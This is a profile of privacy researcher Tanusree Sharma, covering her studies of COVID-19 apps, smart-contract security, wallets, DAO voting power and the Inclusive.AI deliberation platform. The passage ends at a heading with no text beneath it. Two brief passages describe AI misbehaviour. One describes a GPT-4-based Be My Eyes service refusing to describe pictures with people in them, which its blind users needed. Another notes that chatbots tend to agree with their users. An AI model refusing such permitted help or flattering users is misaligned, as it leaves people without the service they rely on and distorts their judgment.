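# Tanusree Sharma: from usable-security research at Illinois to AI governance at Penn State

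## Who is Tanusree Sharma, and how did she train as a privacy researcher?

Tanusree Sharma is a security and privacy researcher from Bangladesh. She has been an assistant professor in Pennsylvania State University's College of Information Sciences and Technology since August 2024. She earned her doctorate at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where her early papers dealt with the privacy of mobile apps. By the end of her doctorate, she and her colleagues had built a platform where members of the public discuss and then vote on how an AI model should behave. Much of her current work concerns AI governance, the rules and procedures people use to decide how AI systems may work.

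Sharma came to a political question, who gets to decide what an AI model does, from a technical field that studies passwords, app permissions and encryption keys. According to Penn State, she believes the public has had few meaningful chances to help develop, govern or change AI systems, and that the systems may therefore not meet the needs of diverse communities.

Sharma trained in usable security and privacy, the study of how people understand and use security and privacy tools, and how to design tools they can use correctly. In its *Human-Centered Cybersecurity Community of Interest*, the US standards agency NIST treats "usable security" as another name for human-centered cybersecurity and includes social, organizational, and technological influences on people in the subject.

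Passwords are the everyday example. Many websites demand a capital letter, a digit and a symbol, on the theory that a more varied password is harder to guess. But someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1!" instead, and attackers try that early because it has worked before. If the rules push people to choose something very complex, they may write it down somewhere unsafe. For these reasons NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid such rules, along with routine forced password changes, and instead require a check against a list of common passwords. The old rules would have worked well enough if people picked characters at random. Researchers in usable security treat how people actually behave as a fact the design has to deal with.

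### Education and early posts

Sharma studied information technology at Jahangirnagar University in Dhaka from 2012 to 2016, earning a BSc. Her first papers, all co-authored, were in computer engineering. One was about when a device should switch between kinds of wireless network, and another was about how to distribute data across a cluster of unequal machines. A third, in 2018, proposed a way for governments to verify people's identity through cloud services.

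Her earliest listed work on privacy was for a European Union scheme for data privacy in health, from January to July 2018. She gives only its name and dates, so it is unclear what the work involved. In spring 2019 she taught a course on computer networks at an institution she abbreviates to "UH", from which she lists no degree.

Sharma began her PhD in informatics at Illinois in August 2019 and finished in July 2024. She also spent three summers elsewhere. One was at Cisco, the networking company, as a researcher on cloud privacy, but its date is uncertain. Her CV of October 2024 (Sharma, 2024) gives the summer of 2019, just before the doctorate, while her CVs of May 2025 (Sharma, 2025) and September 2025 (Sharma, 2025) give the summer of 2020, after her first year. The change may be a correction, since both newer versions agree, but she does not explain it. From June to August 2021 she was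 a privacy engineering intern at Google, in a group concerned with third-party privacy. In the summer of 2022 she was a visiting scholar in the Responsible Computing Group of a Max Planck Institute, part of Germany's network of research institutes.

In its introduction to a talk Sharma gave as a doctoral candidate, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics described her research as deeply influenced by her upbringing in Bangladesh. Her publications support this to some extent. With various colleagues, she studied software security practices in Bangladesh and how people there and in India experience targeted advertising.

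### The COVID-19 apps

Sharma's best-known early work, co-authored with Masooda Bashir, came out of the first months of the pandemic. Bashir was then an associate professor at Illinois's School of Information Sciences. She has a doctorate in psychology from Purdue University and, according to her University of Illinois profile, studies the human dimensions of privacy, security, trust and AI.

In the spring of 2020, governments and companies were releasing phone apps to track infections, and several countries were pressing for location surveillance. Sharma and Bashir (2020), in *Use of apps in the COVID-19 response and the loss of privacy*, examined 50 such apps from Google's Play Store, looking at each app's purpose, the access to the phone it required, and what its makers promised about the data. Some apps showed live maps of confirmed cases, some monitored people in home quarantine or sent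 their symptoms to the government, and a few read heart rate or blood oxygen from medical devices over Bluetooth.

Thirty of the 50 apps required many kinds of access to the phone, including contacts, photos, location, camera, microphone and call information. Some disclosed that they would collect a user's age, email address, phone number and postal code. Only 16 indicated that they would anonymize, encrypt and secure the data, and report it only in aggregate. Governments, health ministries and other official bodies had issued 20 of the apps.

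In the comment, Sharma and Bashir also warned that liberties given up in a crisis are hard to win back, citing the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a precedent. Location records can reveal where people travel and whom they know, and a government might use them for other purposes after the pandemic. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation set out legal grounds for handling personal data in an epidemic, but the United States had no comparable framework. Sharma and Bashir could not tell whether the US health privacy law covered the data these apps gathered.

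They wrote that health care providers must use whatever means they have to save lives, and that mass surveillance might prove unavoidable if the pandemic persisted. They wanted safeguards rather than an end to the apps, and pointed to proposals then circulating among security researchers, such as contact tracing that relies on anonymous identifiers and keeps as little data as possible.

The numbers describe the apps' permissions and their makers' promises, not what the apps did with the data. An app may need the camera for a video consultation with a doctor and never misuse it. An app whose makers promised nothing may still have encrypted everything, and one of the 16 that gave assurances may have broken its promise. The sample came only from the Play Store, so it leaves out iPhone apps. In its news release, the University of Illinois loosely described the 16 out of 50, nearly a third, as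 only "a handful". Still, permissions and promises are most of what an ordinary person can see before installing an app, and on that evidence a user in May 2020 usually had no assurance that the data would be safe.

The comment appeared in *Nature Medicine*, although Sharma's website gives the outlet as *Nature* and two of her CVs give it as "Nature Communication". *Nature* and *Nature Communications* are both separate journals from *Nature Medicine*. The article's permanent identifier leads to *Nature Medicine*, and the University of Illinois named that journal in its announcement, *Bashir and Sharma author article in Nature Medicine on privacy protection* (2020). The comment is only three pages long, so describing it simply as "a *Nature* paper" would mislead readers.

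Four more papers on COVID-19 apps followed in 2020 and 2021. Sharma and Bashir wrote three with other Illinois colleagues: a case study with Tian Wang on advocating for users' privacy, a paper with Hunter Dyer on user-centered privacy controls, and one with Dyer and Roy Campbell on assessing the risks from the apps' vulnerabilities. Sharma wrote the fourth, a comparison of privacy practices around the world, with Md Mirajul Islam, Anupam Das, SM Taiabul Haque and Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed.

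Bashir also co-wrote Sharma's studies of phishing emails, smartphone privacy apps and privacy protection in cloud computing. She was Sharma's main collaborator between 2019 and 2021, and a co-author on nearly everything Sharma published in those years, but Sharma's doctoral adviser was someone else, according to the university's records.

### Yang Wang and the doctoral committee

Sharma's adviser was Yang Wang, who holds posts in information science and computer science at Illinois and co-directs its Social Computing Systems Lab. She named him as her adviser on a student web page from her third year, and he later chaired her thesis committee.

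Wang works on what he calls inclusive privacy. According to the University of Illinois' *Dr. Yang Wang* profile, his research focuses on designing privacy mechanisms for marginalized users. For example, most people look over a photo before sharing it and notice the bank statement on the table. A blind person cannot make that check, so a privacy setting that depends on it offers them little protection. Sharma studied this problem in her doctoral work, and her later research on AI also reflects the wider concern that designers tend to leave out certain people.

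Wang and the three other committee members had all done research with Sharma. Yun Huang, also of Illinois's School of Information Sciences, specializes in social computing and how people interact with AI, and had published with Sharma on artists who sell digital tokens. Andrew Miller had worked with her on the security habits of people who write smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically when their conditions are met. Sauvik Das, of Carnegie Mellon University, had worked with her on cryptocurrency wallets, including one for blind users.

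### The thesis

Sharma submitted her dissertation, *Engaging people in ethical AI development: Design, dataset creation, and decision-making* (Sharma, 2024), in July 2024. In the abstract, she writes that AI developers had documented their design choices poorly, trained models on a small number of datasets, and decided how to deploy the models without any transparent or democratic process. She argues that this does the most harm to people with disabilities and minority groups. She proposes involving users in design, dataset creation, and decision-making.

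For the design stage, Sharma studied what people expect of services that run on AI, such as search engines and targeted advertising. Much of this work concerns data minimization, the principle that a service should collect only the data it needs for its purpose. She asked users to judge what data was needed, and found that they considered the quality of the service and the type, amount and recency of the data. She also found that bounded rationality can impair their assessment of the risks. People decide with limited information and attention, so they may miss a danger that an expert would see.

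She developed a method for building an image dataset with blind contributors, to help researchers train software to spot private content in a picture before its owner shares it. She describes the result, BivPriv, as the first "disability-first" dataset. The contributors were willing to take part in AI development, but they expected to hear how researchers and companies would use their contributions.

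For the last part, on decisions, Sharma examined decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members vote on decisions under rules written partly in smart contracts, with votes usually weighted by tokens. She then used their methods in Inclusive.AI, the platform for public discussion and voting on AI behavior. OpenAI funded that project with a grant, and the University of Illinois described it as a critical component of her dissertation in *OpenAI-funded project aims to represent underserved groups in AI development*.

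The first part of the thesis raises a problem for the last. If users misjudge the risks to their own data, their votes may be a poor guide to how an AI model ought to behave. Sharma's abstract contains at least the start of an answer. She writes that a fair process also has to consider how well it resists disruption, who holds power among the participants, and how it combines their preferences. But these are conditions on the procedure, and a vote could meet them even if the participants were badly informed. Discussion before the vote is supposed to help with that, though experiments are needed to test whether it does.

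The thesis is also a selective account of her five years at Illinois. On the university's page for informatics students, she had described her field as usable privacy and security, applied to blockchain, decentralized finance and "Cloud/AI Technology". The thesis frames all of its research around AI and presents her studies of search engines and advertising as studies of AI systems. Its abstract omits her work on smart-contract developers and cryptocurrency wallets, which was a large part of what she published as a student.

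### The Karat award

In 2024 Sharma won the John Karat Usable Privacy and Security Student Research Award from the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS). The award honors a late researcher known for mentoring students. USENIX's *Call for Nominations* (2024) lists three criteria: research in usable privacy and security, mentoring, and service to the research community. Each nomination needed the student's three best papers in the field and three letters of support. The letters had to describe what the student had personally contributed to those papers, which matters because most papers in the field, including most of Sharma's, have four or more authors.

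The award therefore recognizes more than publications. Sharma lists thirteen students she mentored during her doctorate, from high school pupils to graduate students. Several became her co-authors, including Hunter Dyer on the COVID-19 papers. She also lists service on a workshop on inclusive privacy and security from 2021 to 2023.

She shared the award with Miranda Wei, a doctoral student at the University of Washington. Wei, who earned a degree in political science before entering the field, studies how social factors affect people's security and privacy. *Looking into places others are not*, a profile from the Allen School, the university's computer science school, highlights her analysis of TikTok videos in which people explain how to use technology to monitor or control family members and romantic partners.

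## What did her doctoral research find about security, privacy and decentralized organizations?

As a doctoral student, Sharma often studied systems that give individuals tasks that a bank or software company would otherwise handle, such as keeping a cryptographic key safe or deciding how long to store personal data. She was first author of five studies on how people manage these tasks, published in 2023 and 2024 and all co-written with her adviser, Yang Wang.

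### Smart contracts and wallet keys

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so that no single company or government controls it. Smart contracts are programs stored on that record. For example, a smart contract might hold a borrower's deposit and release it automatically once the borrower repays the loan. Some contracts control large sums, and their code is often public, so thieves can search it for mistakes. Nobody can alter a transaction once the network has recorded it.

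One well-known mistake is called reentrancy. Suppose a contract lets customers withdraw money, but sends the payment before lowering the customer's balance. An attacker can write a second program that reacts to the payment by requesting another withdrawal. The balance has not changed yet, so the contract pays again, and this repeats until the money runs out. In 2016 an attacker used this flaw to take tens of millions of dollars from an investment fund called The DAO.

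In *A Mixed-Methods Study of Security Practices of Smart Contract Developers* (2023), Sharma and her Illinois colleagues Zhixuan Zhou, Andrew Miller and Wang examined whether developers notice such flaws. They interviewed 29 developers, who each had up to 25 minutes to review a contract containing two planted flaws and could use any tools they liked.

Fifteen developers reviewed a contract with a reentrancy flaw and an unchecked call, which lets the program continue even if an operation has failed. Eight found the reentrancy flaw and six found the unchecked call. The other 14 reviewed a contract in which a number could exceed the largest value the program can store and unauthorized users could run a restricted function. Four found the number problem and six found the missing restriction. Overall, 13 of the 29 developers found neither flaw in their contract.

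Results were worse in a follow-up survey, where 171 respondents each reviewed a short piece of code with one flaw and only 35 found it. In the interviews, seven of the nine developers with more than three years' experience found at least one flaw, compared with two of the ten with a year or less, but the differences were not statistically significant. Even in the survey's most experienced group, only 23% found the flaw.

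Most participants did not treat security as a top priority. They said they had to release products quickly, that they copied code from popular projects which others had presumably checked, or that an outside auditor would look at the contract later. Some also lacked the knowledge to use the material they found. One newcomer spent much of the session learning what the standard token contract does and found a trusted version of it, but still saw no critical issues. A developer with three years' experience used the same reference code, spotted the reentrancy flaw by reading, and confirmed it with an automated checker. Only four interviewees used security tools in the review, and several of them still missed flaws.

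Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the 25-minute limit is a weakness of the study, because a careful reviewer might want more time. But they told the developers to look for vulnerabilities, which someone rushing to release a product may not do.

Cryptocurrency owners need a private key, a long secret number, to make any payment from their accounts. Many let a company keep the key. They can reset a forgotten password, but they may lose their money if the company collapses, as the exchanges Mt. Gox and FTX did. Others keep the key themselves, usually in a file or as a seed phrase, a list of words from which software can rebuild the key. If they lose every copy of the key and phrase, nobody can restore their access.

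Sharma, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Custodial!*, tested a wallet that stores no key anywhere. Vivek Nair and Dawn Song, of the University of California, Berkeley, had already proposed the design, which rebuilds the key from ordinary login details whenever the owner needs it. Sharma and Nair contributed equally to the new paper, and Song, Wang and a high school student, Henry Wang, were the other authors. The wallet works as follows:

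1. The owner chooses a password, links an authenticator app that generates temporary codes, and registers an email address as a backup.
2. To log in, the owner enters the password and the current code. Software on the owner's device converts each of them into a fixed piece of secret material. Since the code keeps changing, the software also uses public data, updated at each login, so that different codes give the same result.
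3. The software combines the two pieces into the key on the owner's device. No company needs to hold the key.
4. If the owner forgets the password or loses the phone, a check by email supplies a replacement for the missing piece.

The last step uses a technique called secret sharing. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each piece is another point on the line. Any two points determine the line, so an owner with three can lose one and still recover the secret. A thief with only one point learns nothing about the secret, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height.

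The team built this wallet and two others for comparison, one with a company-held key and one with a key file and seed phrase. All three looked alike so that branding and layout would not affect the results. Twenty-seven people tried all three in random order, creating an account, logging in from a second device and recovering from a lost password, phone or key file. On a standard usability questionnaire, the new wallet scored 87.94 out of 100, 37% above the seed-phrase wallet. Participants also finished tasks 71% faster. The new wallet performed about as well as the one with the company-held key.

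Some participants found it hard to believe that they held the key themselves. Eight of them, including experienced users, were confused because logging in with email and an authenticator felt so much like using a company's service. One man said he would use the new wallet himself but recommend the seed-phrase one to others, because they might blame him if something went wrong. Yet seed phrases can be weak in practice. They are supposed to stay offline, but several participants kept theirs in cloud storage or a notes file.

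The wallets ran on a test network, and 17 of the 27 participants had a technology background. A single session also cannot show whether an ordinary owner could recover real savings years later. The study provides good evidence that the new wallet is easier to use than a seed phrase, but weaker evidence about whether people would trust it with their money.

### Private photographs and search histories

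Software that warns a blind person about a bank statement in a photo has to be trained on pictures of private things, but asking people to photograph their own would expose the kind of information the software is meant to protect. Sharma and seven colleagues, including Abigale Stangl, Leah Findlater and Danna Gurari, worked on this problem in *Disability-first Design and Creation of a Dataset* (2023), which describes BivPriv, the dataset in her thesis. They collected the material with blind people, the intended users of such software. *BIV-Priv-Seg* (2024), by many of the same researchers, is about locating the private content within a photo. A likely limit is that people who know they are contributing to a dataset may photograph private things differently from how they capture them by accident, so software trained on those pictures might miss a bill in the background of a family photo.

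Sharma also studied web search, where people constantly hand over personal data, often without noticing. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires data minimization, but the rule is difficult to apply because someone has to judge which data are necessary. Some computer scientists have defined necessity by performance, so that a service stops collecting data when more would no longer improve the results.

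Sharma wrote *I'm not convinced that they don't collect more than is necessary* (2024) with Wang and with Lin Kyi and Asia Biega of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. They interviewed 25 search engine users in the European Union and the United Kingdom, explained data minimization to them in a video, and asked them to sketch the controls they wanted. They then showed the sketches to 10 experts in privacy, law and search technology.

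Users rated how long a search engine needs to keep each kind of data, and their answers depended on the subject of the search. On a scale where 1 meant not at all, 2 a few days and 6 indefinitely, financial searches averaged 1.77, and political and medical searches 2.16. People were more relaxed about location, as long as the search engine kept only the city or country. One participant had given Google Maps a neighbor's address as her own. Participants were also more willing to let a search engine keep medical searches if this helped other people, such as those looking up the symptoms of a rare disease.

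Most of the users wanted settings to choose which kinds of data a search engine keeps, how much, and for how long. Many also wanted the search engine to recognize a sensitive query and offer a search that leaves no record. The experts thought both ideas were practical. They liked a third proposal, an alert when a company collects more data than the law allows, but doubted that anyone could yet measure this automatically or that companies would cooperate.

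They rejected one popular idea outright because it could have reduced privacy. Several users wanted separate tabs for their own searches and searches for other people, so that looking for a friend's gift or reading about a child's illness would not distort their own profile. But the tabs would label the data, and a company could use the second tab to build a profile of the child. Mixed searches make it harder to tell who is who. Some users also assumed that chatbots such as ChatGPT collect less data than search engines because chatbots did not seem to need it.

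These findings support giving users a choice, but also having experts check the options. They do not show that the controls would protect anyone, since the team did not build or test them. *Rescriber* (2024), a paper on a tool for removing personal details from messages to chatbots, overstates the study by citing it as evidence that user control can "significantly enhance" privacy in search engines. The participants, recruited through an online research platform, were also unusually well educated.

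### Who holds power in a DAO

The members of a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) might vote on how to spend a shared fund or change a piece of software. They vote with tokens, digital units often sold on the open market, so in most DAOs a wealthy member can buy more votes. *The DAO*, the fund robbed in 2016, was an early example of a DAO.

Supporters see DAOs as a democratic alternative to companies run by boards and large shareholders. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) examined how democratic ten of them were. Sharma led the team from Illinois and Berkeley, which included Yujin Kwon, Miller, Song and Wang, and the paper appeared at an IEEE blockchain conference in 2024. From more than 4,000 DAOs, the team chose ten that varied in purpose and were popular or valuable. They analyzed votes, proposals and contract code, and held interviews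 and group sessions with people who ran or worked in DAOs.

They measured the concentration of voting power in several ways. One was the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If voter *i* holds *xᵢ* tokens and there are *n* voters, it equals the sum of |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| over all pairs of voters, divided by 2*n* times the total number of tokens. It is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 when one voter holds nearly everything. Another was the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of voters who could together control the outcome.

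| DAO | Voters | Gini coefficient | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompoundDAO | 2,483 | 0.98 | 15 |
| BitDAO | 284 | 0.96 | 6 |
| AssangeDAO | 1,066 | 0.84 | 50 |
| Proof of Humanity | 3,086 | 0.05 | 1,448 |
| BanklessDAO | 3,234 | 0.70 | 268 |
| KrauseHouse | 592 | 0.91 | 7 |
| LivePeer | 368 | 0.91 | 9 |
| Meta Gamma Delta | 19 | 0.03 | 9 |
| MolochDAO | 15 | 0.73 | 2 |
| dxDAO | 278 | 0.99 | 1 |

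Fifteen of CompoundDAO's 2,483 voters could therefore decide a vote together. A third measure, entropy, gives a similar result. Entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is each voter's share of the tokens, and it rises as power spreads out. CompoundDAO's entropy of 5.86 is what about 58 voters with equal shares would have. The result for dxDAO may reflect a fault in the data, because its entropy was so close to zero that one voter would have held nearly all the tokens.

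Large holders also had more success with their own proposals. Companies and well-known individuals submitted 101 of 128 CompoundDAO proposals, and about 89% of their proposals passed, compared with half of those from ordinary members. In five of the ten DAOs, voters with more tokens took part more often. Interviewees said that some large holders coordinate in private chats, that many members copy them without reading the proposal, and that voting against them can feel like a risk to one's reputation.

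Power became more concentrated over time in five DAOs that tied votes to token holdings, but it spread out in Proof of Humanity and Meta Gamma Delta, which give each person one vote.

Sharma and colleagues measured autonomy by looking at what happened after a vote. In the most autonomous DAOs, a smart contract carries out the decision automatically. In five of the ten, a small group of keyholders had to approve the transaction, and in LivePeer two out of three were enough. These keyholders could in principle ignore the vote. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a later paper on democracy in DAOs, also lists this as a risk of voting outside the blockchain, though such voting is cheaper and easier. Open defiance seems to have been rare, but the records were poor. KrauseHouse members passed 113 proposals, of which 14 were never carried out and 44 had an unknown outcome. About three quarters of its proposals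 also depended on outsiders to carry them out.

The data identify accounts rather than people. If one person owns several accounts, power is even more concentrated than the figures suggest, and one account can also represent a whole group. The sample is also narrow, with only ten DAOs, chosen partly for their popularity. Sharma and her colleagues later extended the work to 100 DAOs in *Future of Algorithmic Organization* (2024), and found that the degree of decentralization varied with the type of DAO, the market value of its tokens and the distribution of voting power.

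Anyone who proposes a DAO as a democratic tool therefore has to decide how people get their votes. A smart contract can count votes in public and carry out the result even when 15 accounts control the outcome. Sharma and colleagues suggested tokens that members cannot sell, or quadratic voting, which makes each extra vote cost more than the last. One person, one vote is another option, but it requires a way to stop people from registering twice and does not guarantee that many will take part. Meta Gamma Delta, which had the most equal distribution of votes in the study, had only 19 voters.

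## How did she come to AI governance, and what did Inclusive.AI show?

Sharma came to AI governance through her work on DAOs. In May 2023 OpenAI announced Democratic Inputs to AI, a grant program for teams testing ways for the public to help decide how AI models behave. A team from Illinois, Berkeley and Stanford proposed borrowing the voting methods of DAOs, and OpenAI gave it $110,000 for one year. According to the University of Illinois, OpenAI considered over 800 proposals and funded ten. But OpenAI's own *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applicants and $100,000 for each team.

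Yang Wang, Yun Huang and Sharma led the project at Illinois, and Sharma made it part of her dissertation. Jongwon Park, then an undergraduate in computer science, and Yiren Liu also worked on it there. The Berkeley members were Dawn Song, who co-directs a center on decentralized technology, and Yujin Kwon, who had worked on the DAO study and later published as Yujin Potter. Jeff Hancock and Sunny Liu came from Stanford's Social Media Lab, which Hancock founded. Penn State also mentions collaborators from OpenAI in *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*, but the main paper's nine authors all work at universities.

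Sharma told Penn State that efforts to govern AI are "largely top-down, controlled by big tech corporations and institutions". Companies collect opinions from users, but she argues that surveys give people no chance to discuss ideas, learn from one another or reach a shared decision. She wants a system that reflects broad public opinion and still protects minority views on sensitive issues.

In *Inclusive.AI*, their interim report to OpenAI, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues describe Be My Eyes, an app that helps blind people find out what is in front of their camera. The app added a service that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 but would not describe pictures with people in them, and blind users protested. The team attributes this to a design decision about privacy, which the developers made without asking the people who depended on the app. A survey might have caught that problem too. The case for discussion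 is stronger when people have not yet formed a view, or when a change would help one group and harm another.

### How the platform works

In the first experiment, participants signed up to Inclusive.AI by email, and the platform created a blockchain wallet for each in the background. They then saw a picture that DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator at the time, had made from the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO", with the nurse as a woman and the CEO as a man. The platform asked whether they would want it presented differently, and a chatbot then asked what they wanted and why.

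Next came a group discussion, with suggested topics in case nobody knew where to start. Finally, participants received voting tokens and divided them among four options:

- keep the model as it was
- use additional information about the user
- track and apply the user's preferences
- add specific flags or tags to requests

Inclusive.AI held its votes on Snapshot, a service that many DAOs use for voting outside the blockchain. A DAO can use a smart contract to enforce the result of a vote, but no smart contract could change DALL·E to carry out the decision.

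### What quadratic voting does

The team compared weighted voting, in which each token counts as one vote, with quadratic voting, in which the number of votes is the square root of the number of tokens used. Under quadratic voting, 4 tokens give 2 votes and 16 give 4.

Suppose ten voters share 100 tokens in a 20/80 distribution, so two people hold 40 tokens each and the other eight hold 2.5 each. The two large holders vote against the other eight, and everyone spends all their tokens. Weighted voting gives the large holders an 80 to 20 win. Quadratic voting produces a tie, because the large holders have 2 × √40 votes and the small holders have 8 × √2.5, both about 12.65. The same distribution would produce a tie in a group of any size, since each large holder has 16 times as many tokens as a small holder and therefore four times as many votes, but there are four times as many small holders.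 With one person, one vote, the eight would win 8 to 2.

Sharma and her colleagues also argue that quadratic voting protects minorities, but in the example it helps the eight, who are the majority. If all ten voters have 10 tokens each and seven disagree with three, weighted voting gives 70 to 30 and quadratic voting gives about 22.1 to 9.5, so the minority loses by the same ratio under both.

The usual argument that quadratic voting protects minorities assumes a series of votes on different issues, so that a small group can save its tokens for the issue it cares about most while others spend theirs elsewhere. But participants in Inclusive.AI voted on a single proposal with four options, and quadratic voting can even hurt a determined minority on a ballot like that. Suppose ten voters have 16 tokens each. Four put everything on option A, and six split their tokens equally between B and C.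 In weighted voting, A wins with 64 votes, against 48 each for B and C. In quadratic voting, A gets only 16 votes, and B and C get about 17 each.

### The experiment on stereotyped images

Sharma, Potter and colleagues published the full results in *Scientific Reports* in March 2026. *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* reports on 177 participants, of whom 102 came from Global South countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and 75 were blind people in the United States. The platform randomly assigned participants to weighted or quadratic voting, and to equal tokens or a 20/80 distribution.

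In the first method, participants divided their tokens among the options, which is weighted voting. The paper calls this method "ranked voting", and Wang had spoken of ranked choice voting when the project began, but participants did not rank the options.

The number of participants also varies between accounts. The interim report gives 183, with 81 in the second group, while the final paper gives 177, with 75 in that group. The University of Illinois' *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI* gives 235 without explanation. That figure may include a 56-person pilot study, although adding 56 to the other two totals gives 239 and 233. The average satisfaction scores are identical in the interim report and the final paper, so the team may not have recalculated them for the smaller sample.

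The table shows the average percentage of tokens that participants gave to each option.

| Group | Method | Tokens | Keep model | Use more user information | Track preferences | Add flags or tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South | Quadratic | Equal | 16 | 16 | 32 | 26 |
| Global South | Quadratic | 20/80 | 9 | 15 | 34 | 26 |
| Global South | Weighted | Equal | 15 | 25 | 32 | 21 |
| Global South | Weighted | 20/80 | 11 | 28 | 30 | 23 |
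| Blind, US | Quadratic | Equal | 12 | 21 | 28 | 33 |
| Blind, US | Quadratic | 20/80 | 11 | 21 | 32 | 34 |
| Blind, US | Weighted | Equal | 5 | 18 | 36 | 41 |
| Blind, US | Weighted | 20/80 | 11 | 28 | 38 | 22 |

Some rows add up to well under 100, perhaps because some people left tokens unspent. The averages also weight every person equally, so they are not the official result in the 20/80 conditions.

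In the Global South group, the voting method was statistically significantly associated with how people divided their tokens (p = 0.02). If the method had no effect, a difference this large would appear only about 2% of the time, and researchers usually accept anything below 5%. The main difference was that quadratic voters gave about 11 percentage points less to the option of using more information about the user. The voting method had no significant effect among blind participants (p = 0.37), and how tokens were distributed to participants had no significant effect in either group. A further analysis allowed the effect of each factor to depend on the other. Sharma and colleagues describe its result for token distribution among blind participants as significant, but the p-value was 0.08. In the same analysis, the voting method no longer had a significant effect in the Global South group.

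Participants also rated how democratic the process felt, using questions adapted from Varieties of Democracy, a project that measures democracy in different countries. People with equal tokens found the process more decisive and were less worried about unexpected outcomes, by almost a point on a five-point scale. Those who used quadratic voting rated the process 0.39 points fairer than those who used weighted voting did, but gave it slightly lower scores for participatory democracy and civil liberties. The team favors quadratic voting with equal tokens, partly because participants in that condition were especially likely to feel that the voting method meaningfully included their voice.

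Sharma and colleagues overstate their results when they write that quadratic voting gave marginalized people in the study significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have. They did not test one person, one vote. Everyone in the experiment also belonged to one of two groups that the team considered underserved, and the groups took part in separate rounds, so marginalized participants never faced a more powerful majority.

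In the discussions, neither group rejected stereotypes outright. Several participants thought the picture was accurate because most nurses are women, and many wanted the model to offer several images to choose from, which was not one of the four options in the vote. The most popular option in the Global South group was for the model to track its users' preferences, although some participants worried about privacy. Sharma's earlier research on data minimization suggests that people might have voted differently if they could have specified which data the model would keep and for how long.

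It is also unclear how much the discussion changed votes. One disabled participant said it helped refine their preferences, but many others said in exit interviews that they still voted according to their individual preferences. Conversations between participants produced more considered answers and more disagreement than chats with the AI. The team suggests this may be because chatbots tend to agree with their users. Every condition included discussion, so the experiment cannot show whether discussion leads to better decisions than a survey.

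### The experiment on political video

The team chose a more divisive subject for its second experiment. For *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2025), Sharma, Potter and colleagues first interviewed ten US journalists and media specialists about how they analyze political video. The interviewees were shown footage of a presidential debate and ChatGPT's summary of it. They found the summary factually accurate but thought it missed the hostility between the candidates, including the personal attacks.

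In the study, 114 US residents used Inclusive.AI to discuss GPT-4's account of a six-minute clip from a 2020 debate between Donald Trump and Joe Biden. They had 48 hours to vote on how the model should change. Sharma and colleagues write in the abstract that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes", but the top two options ranked the same in all four conditions. Providing more specific facts came first, receiving on average between 33% and 43% of participants' tokens, and analyzing the speakers' emotions came second.

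Participants with equal tokens again rated the process higher, this time for political equality (by 0.81 points, p < 0.001). Across the two experiments, the evidence for quadratic voting is weaker and less consistent. Quadratic voting with equal tokens reduced concern about unexpected outcomes, but people who used it with a 20/80 distribution gave the voting process its highest average rating, 4.17 out of 5. The team also credits quadratic voting with a stronger sense of liberal democracy, but quadratic voters in the image experiment had given liberal democracy a slightly lower score.

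### Objections

Both studies measure whether people felt that the process was democratic, not whether it was. In the image paper, Sharma and colleagues treat high ratings as proof that their voting process is democratic, but people can enjoy a vote that has no effect. The survey questions, printed in the preprint of the video study, *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024), also ask about things participants could not know. One asks whether developers will put users' interests ahead of their own preferences, so a high score on it reflects what participants hoped would happen.

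The samples were small, with 18 to 30 people in each condition when the two groups in the image study are counted separately. Participants in that study received $40 for about an hour, while those in the video study received $30. The team recruited some of the image study's participants through its own contacts and Facebook page. People who are well paid, or who know the researchers, may give generous ratings. The team also concludes that its process can make people more satisfied than centralized decisions do, but it didn't test a centralized process. It plans to compare Inclusive.AI with company moderation, expert audits and voting without discussion, which would be a much better test.

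In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) criticize OpenAI's program more broadly. They reviewed all ten projects and interviewed members of some teams, though not Sharma's. They argue that the program assumed that participation should be large-scale, focus on one general-purpose model and produce abstract principles that most people accept. They also quote Marci Harris, of the civic technology organization POPVOX, who called such exercises "market research" because the results do not bind the company. OpenAI had said from the start that the experiments would not be binding, and had acknowledged the risk that companies use limited participation to avoid regulation.

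Moats and Ganguly were kinder to Inclusive.AI itself, crediting it as the only project that deliberately sought out groups who might get too little attention in a representative sample. They also note that it tested more than one way of voting. Their main concern was that satisfaction depended on how much participants already trusted AI. If so, a chatbot may be a poor moderator for people who distrust AI. The final results give this concern some support, since people who expected AI to treat them fairly tended to rate the voting more highly, with correlations of about 0.3.

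Their own small focus group points to another weakness. They asked teachers in Kolkata about using ChatGPT to write quizzes, expecting them to object to culturally foreign examples. The teachers were more worried that students across the country would learn to predict the questions. Sharma's team also chose the problem in advance, and many of its participants saw little problem with a picture of a female nurse. Participants could influence the options but not put their own proposals to a vote, which the team lists as a limitation and wants to change.

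Participants raised the enforcement problem themselves. One blind user doubted that developers would "do the right thing", given commercial pressure, lack of time and little regard for disabled people's input. In the video study, Sharma and colleagues respond that governments should issue guidelines and auditors should check whether companies comply. This is reasonable, but it means the platform needs outside regulation to solve the problem of top-down control.

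### What OpenAI did next

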